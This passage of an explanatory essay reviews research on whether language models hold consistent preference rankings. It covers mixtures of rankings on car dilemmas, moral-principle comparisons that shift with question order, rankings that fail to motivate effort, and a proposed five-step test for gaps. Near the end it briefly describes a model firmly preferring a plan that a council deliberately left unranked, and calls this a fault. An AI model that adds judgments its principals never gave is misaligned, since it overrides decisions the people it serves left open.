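A weakness of the test is that it assumes errors are equally large for all items, whereas the scores in *Utility Engineering* can vary more for some items than for others. Suppose x and y have scores of 2 and 1 that hardly vary, while z averages 0 with a standard deviation of 10. Then x nearly always beats y, and y beats z 54 per cent of the time, but x beats z only 58 per cent of the time. This violates the rule even though there is a single ranking. Some of the observed violations may come from items that a model judges inconsistently. Cycles like the one with the athlete are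 stronger evidence against a single ranking, because with scores of this kind the item with the higher average always wins more than half the time.

Chawla and colleagues then fitted a mixture of up to five rankings. For each choice, the mixture in effect draws one ranking at random and follows it with some error. If the rankings have shares π₁, π₂ and so on, the effective number of rankings is e raised to −Σ π log π. It equals 1 when a single ranking accounts for all the choices and 5 when five rankings have equal shares. People's answers to the car dilemmas fitted three rankings with shares of 59, 26 and 15 per cent, or about 2.6 effective rankings. The ranking with the largest share put children and pregnant women above executives and criminals, and the second did roughly the reverse.

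On the same dilemmas, the language models ranged from 1.0 effective rankings for Gemma 4 31B to 4.9 for DeepSeek-R1 14B. The method allows at most five rankings, and in trials on artificial data it recovered up to four well but did worse with five, so 4.9 is better read as "many" than as a count. When Chawla and colleagues held back some pairs and predicted the choices between them, the mixture of rankings usually did at least as well as a single ranking, with the largest gains on the car dilemmas and half-lives.

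If the fitted rankings work like a set of utility functions, a comparison is settled when all of them agree. But having several rankings doesn't show that a model's values conflict. For example, DeepSeek-R1 placed Denver, the 19th largest city in the United States, third in two of its rankings and 41st in the main one. This disagreement comes from confusion about a fact, and looking up the population would resolve it.

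### Whether models rank moral principles

Wasson, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Do large language models rank moral values?*, asked five models which of two wrongs was worse. Each wrong violated one of seven principles: physical care, emotional care, fairness, liberty, authority, loyalty or sanctity. The examples came in six groups at different levels of severity, and each pair appeared in both orders, giving 60 sets of 21 comparisons across the five models. Wasson and colleagues read the probability of each answer directly from the model instead of estimating it from repeated answers.

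| Test | Sets that passed |
|---|---|
| The more likely answers fit one ranking | 60% |
| They also have a probability of at least 90% | 13% |
| The probabilities fit some mixture of rankings | 22% |

Coin tosses would produce a consistent ranking of seven principles only 0.24 per cent of the time, so the first result is better than it may look. GPT-5.2 accounted for six of the eight sets that passed the second test. The third test is demanding in another way, because every ranking in the mixture is transitive. If a model chooses x over y 90 per cent of the time and y over z 90 per cent of the time, it must choose x over z at least 80 per cent of the time to pass.

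Reversing the order of the two wrongs changed the ranking, or the violations of it, in 26 of 30 cases. In one case, Grok went from ranking violations of physical care as the worst to ranking them as the second least bad. A model can also appear to have a firm ranking because it habitually chooses the first option. If the seven principles always appeared in the same sequence, a model that always chose the first wrong listed would pass all three tests, but reversing the order would reverse its ranking.

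Averaging can hide this instability. When Wasson and colleagues averaged each model's answers over its twelve sets, four of the five models appeared to have a consistent ranking, with violations of physical care worst and violations of loyalty least bad. These average rankings did not match the ranking from any individual set. Averaging over both orders, as Mazeika and colleagues did, removes a bias towards one position, but it can produce a ranking the model does not follow in any single setting.

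### Rankings that do not act as incentives

A ranking may predict a model's new answers well but have little effect on its other behaviour. In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman (2026) fitted rankings for seven models in four areas, including government policies and the number of lives saved in different countries. The rankings correctly predicted 94 per cent of the choices held back for testing.

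The models then wrote essays, grant abstracts, reports on technical failures and translations as entries in a competition. Each model was told that if its entry won, a sponsor would fund a specific outcome. These outcomes came from the top or bottom third of that model's own ranking. Three language models judged pairs of entries without knowing which outcome each would fund. Entries written for a preferred outcome won 51.2 per cent of the time, which is indistinguishable from chance.

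When the instructions urged the model to make an effort, its entries beat those written without the urging 76.8 per cent of the time, so the models could do better work and the judges could recognise it. Larger differences between the two outcomes did not help, and neither did letting the models reason before writing essays. Zhou and Ackerman conclude that coherent choices are not evidence that the preferred outcomes motivate a model.

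That conclusion is only about effort, since none of the writing tasks let a model choose between the outcomes. A model's choices may follow its ranking more closely than its effort does. When Mazeika and colleagues asked open questions, such as which painting to save from a museum fire, the largest models named their highest-scoring option more than 60 per cent of the time. Zhou and Ackerman also describe work by Katarina Slama and colleagues in which models' preferences were reflected in their donation advice and in what they refused to do, but had mixed or no effects on how well they did tasks.

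A model's choices don't always follow its ranking either. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) fitted preferences to models' answers and used them to predict the models' choices in the final round of several games, where no later moves could affect the decision. The predictions differed from the models' actual choices, most consistently in how much money the models ended up with.

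### Why the results seem to disagree

The five main designs measure different things.

| Work | What it measures | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Mazeika and colleagues | How firmly and consistently a model picks an outcome | A gap that the model always fills in the same way |
| Buchanan and Foster, completeness index | Whether the model replies with an offered letter | Any gap |
| Chawla and colleagues | Whether one noisy ranking explains the choices | The difference between conflicting values and confusion |
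| Wasson and colleagues | Whether answers about seven principles fit one ranking or a mixture | What the model would conclude after reasoning |
| Zhou and Ackerman | Whether preferred outcomes improve a model's work | Preferences that affect choices but not effort |

Arithmetic explains some of the disagreement. Seven principles form 35 triples. If each triple had a 1 per cent chance of being a cycle, independently of the others, about 30 per cent of sets of seven would contain at least one cycle. A model could therefore have the very low rate of cycles reported in *Utility Engineering* and still fairly often fail to rank the principles. The items being compared also matter, since an asteroid impact and a kayak are easier to rank than two pedestrians.

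The two findings about mixtures are also compatible. Chawla and colleagues asked whether a mixture of rankings predicts choices better than a single ranking, and Wasson and colleagues asked whether any mixture fits the probabilities. A mixture can predict choices better than a single ranking and still not fit the probabilities.

Reasoning may explain some of the rest. Wasson and colleagues took the model's immediate answer, as did Buchanan and Foster. Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues (2026) found in *Sparks of Rationality* that models complied more often with four standard conditions, including completeness and transitivity, when they reasoned first. But Chawla and colleagues still found violations in reasoning models that were allowed to finish thinking.

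### A test that looks for gaps

These results suggest a test in five steps.

1. Start from the model's task, and test only the comparisons that could change its choice.
2. Allow five answers: the first is better, the second is better, they are equally good, they can't be ranked, or there isn't enough information.
3. Ask in several wordings and in both orders, and examine each version before averaging.
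4. Improve each option slightly and ask again.
5. Give the model the task itself and see what it does.

The second step needs some pairs with known answers. For the town, these could include two copies of plan A, plan A against plan E, and a pair that the council's written instructions leave open. A model fails this preliminary check if it prefers one copy to the other or never says that a pair can't be ranked.

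A model's preference is not settled enough to rely on if it appears in one wording of a question and disappears in another. *Bouba Beats Kiki, and Other Regularities in the Subjective Preferences of LLMs* (Blumer, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) found that models had strong, reproducible preferences in matters of taste, but that seemingly unimportant changes to a question could alter them radically.

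The fourth step is harder when answers vary. Suppose a model chooses A over B half the time and chooses A+, the slightly improved plan, over A 90 per cent of the time. If a single Bradley–Terry score explained its choices, it would also choose A+ over B 90 per cent of the time. If it chooses A+ over B only about half the time, a tie is a poor explanation. The result could come from a gap or from an error that affects A and A+ together, such as an unstable estimate of the value of quiet. Chawla and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't distinguish related errors from multiple rankings. The additional answers from the second step can help separate the two, as can repeating the question after the model has reasoned at length. If the split comes from error, more reasoning should often reduce it.

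In the last step, a single recommendation of A is not enough to show a preference. The tester learns more by rewriting the task with D listed first, or with D slightly improved, and seeing whether the recommendation changes. The tester can also offer swaps from A to D and then from D to E, and check that the model does not accept both. A firm preference for A can also be a fault if the council has deliberately left A and D unranked, because the model is then adding a judgment that nobody gave it.

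Starting from the task keeps the number of questions manageable. Four wordings, two orders and ten repetitions make 80 questions for each pair. Repeating them with the first option improved, and then with the second improved instead, brings the total to 240. The town has three relevant comparisons, among A, B and D, so the test takes 720 questions. Testing every pair among 500 outcomes would take about 30 million.
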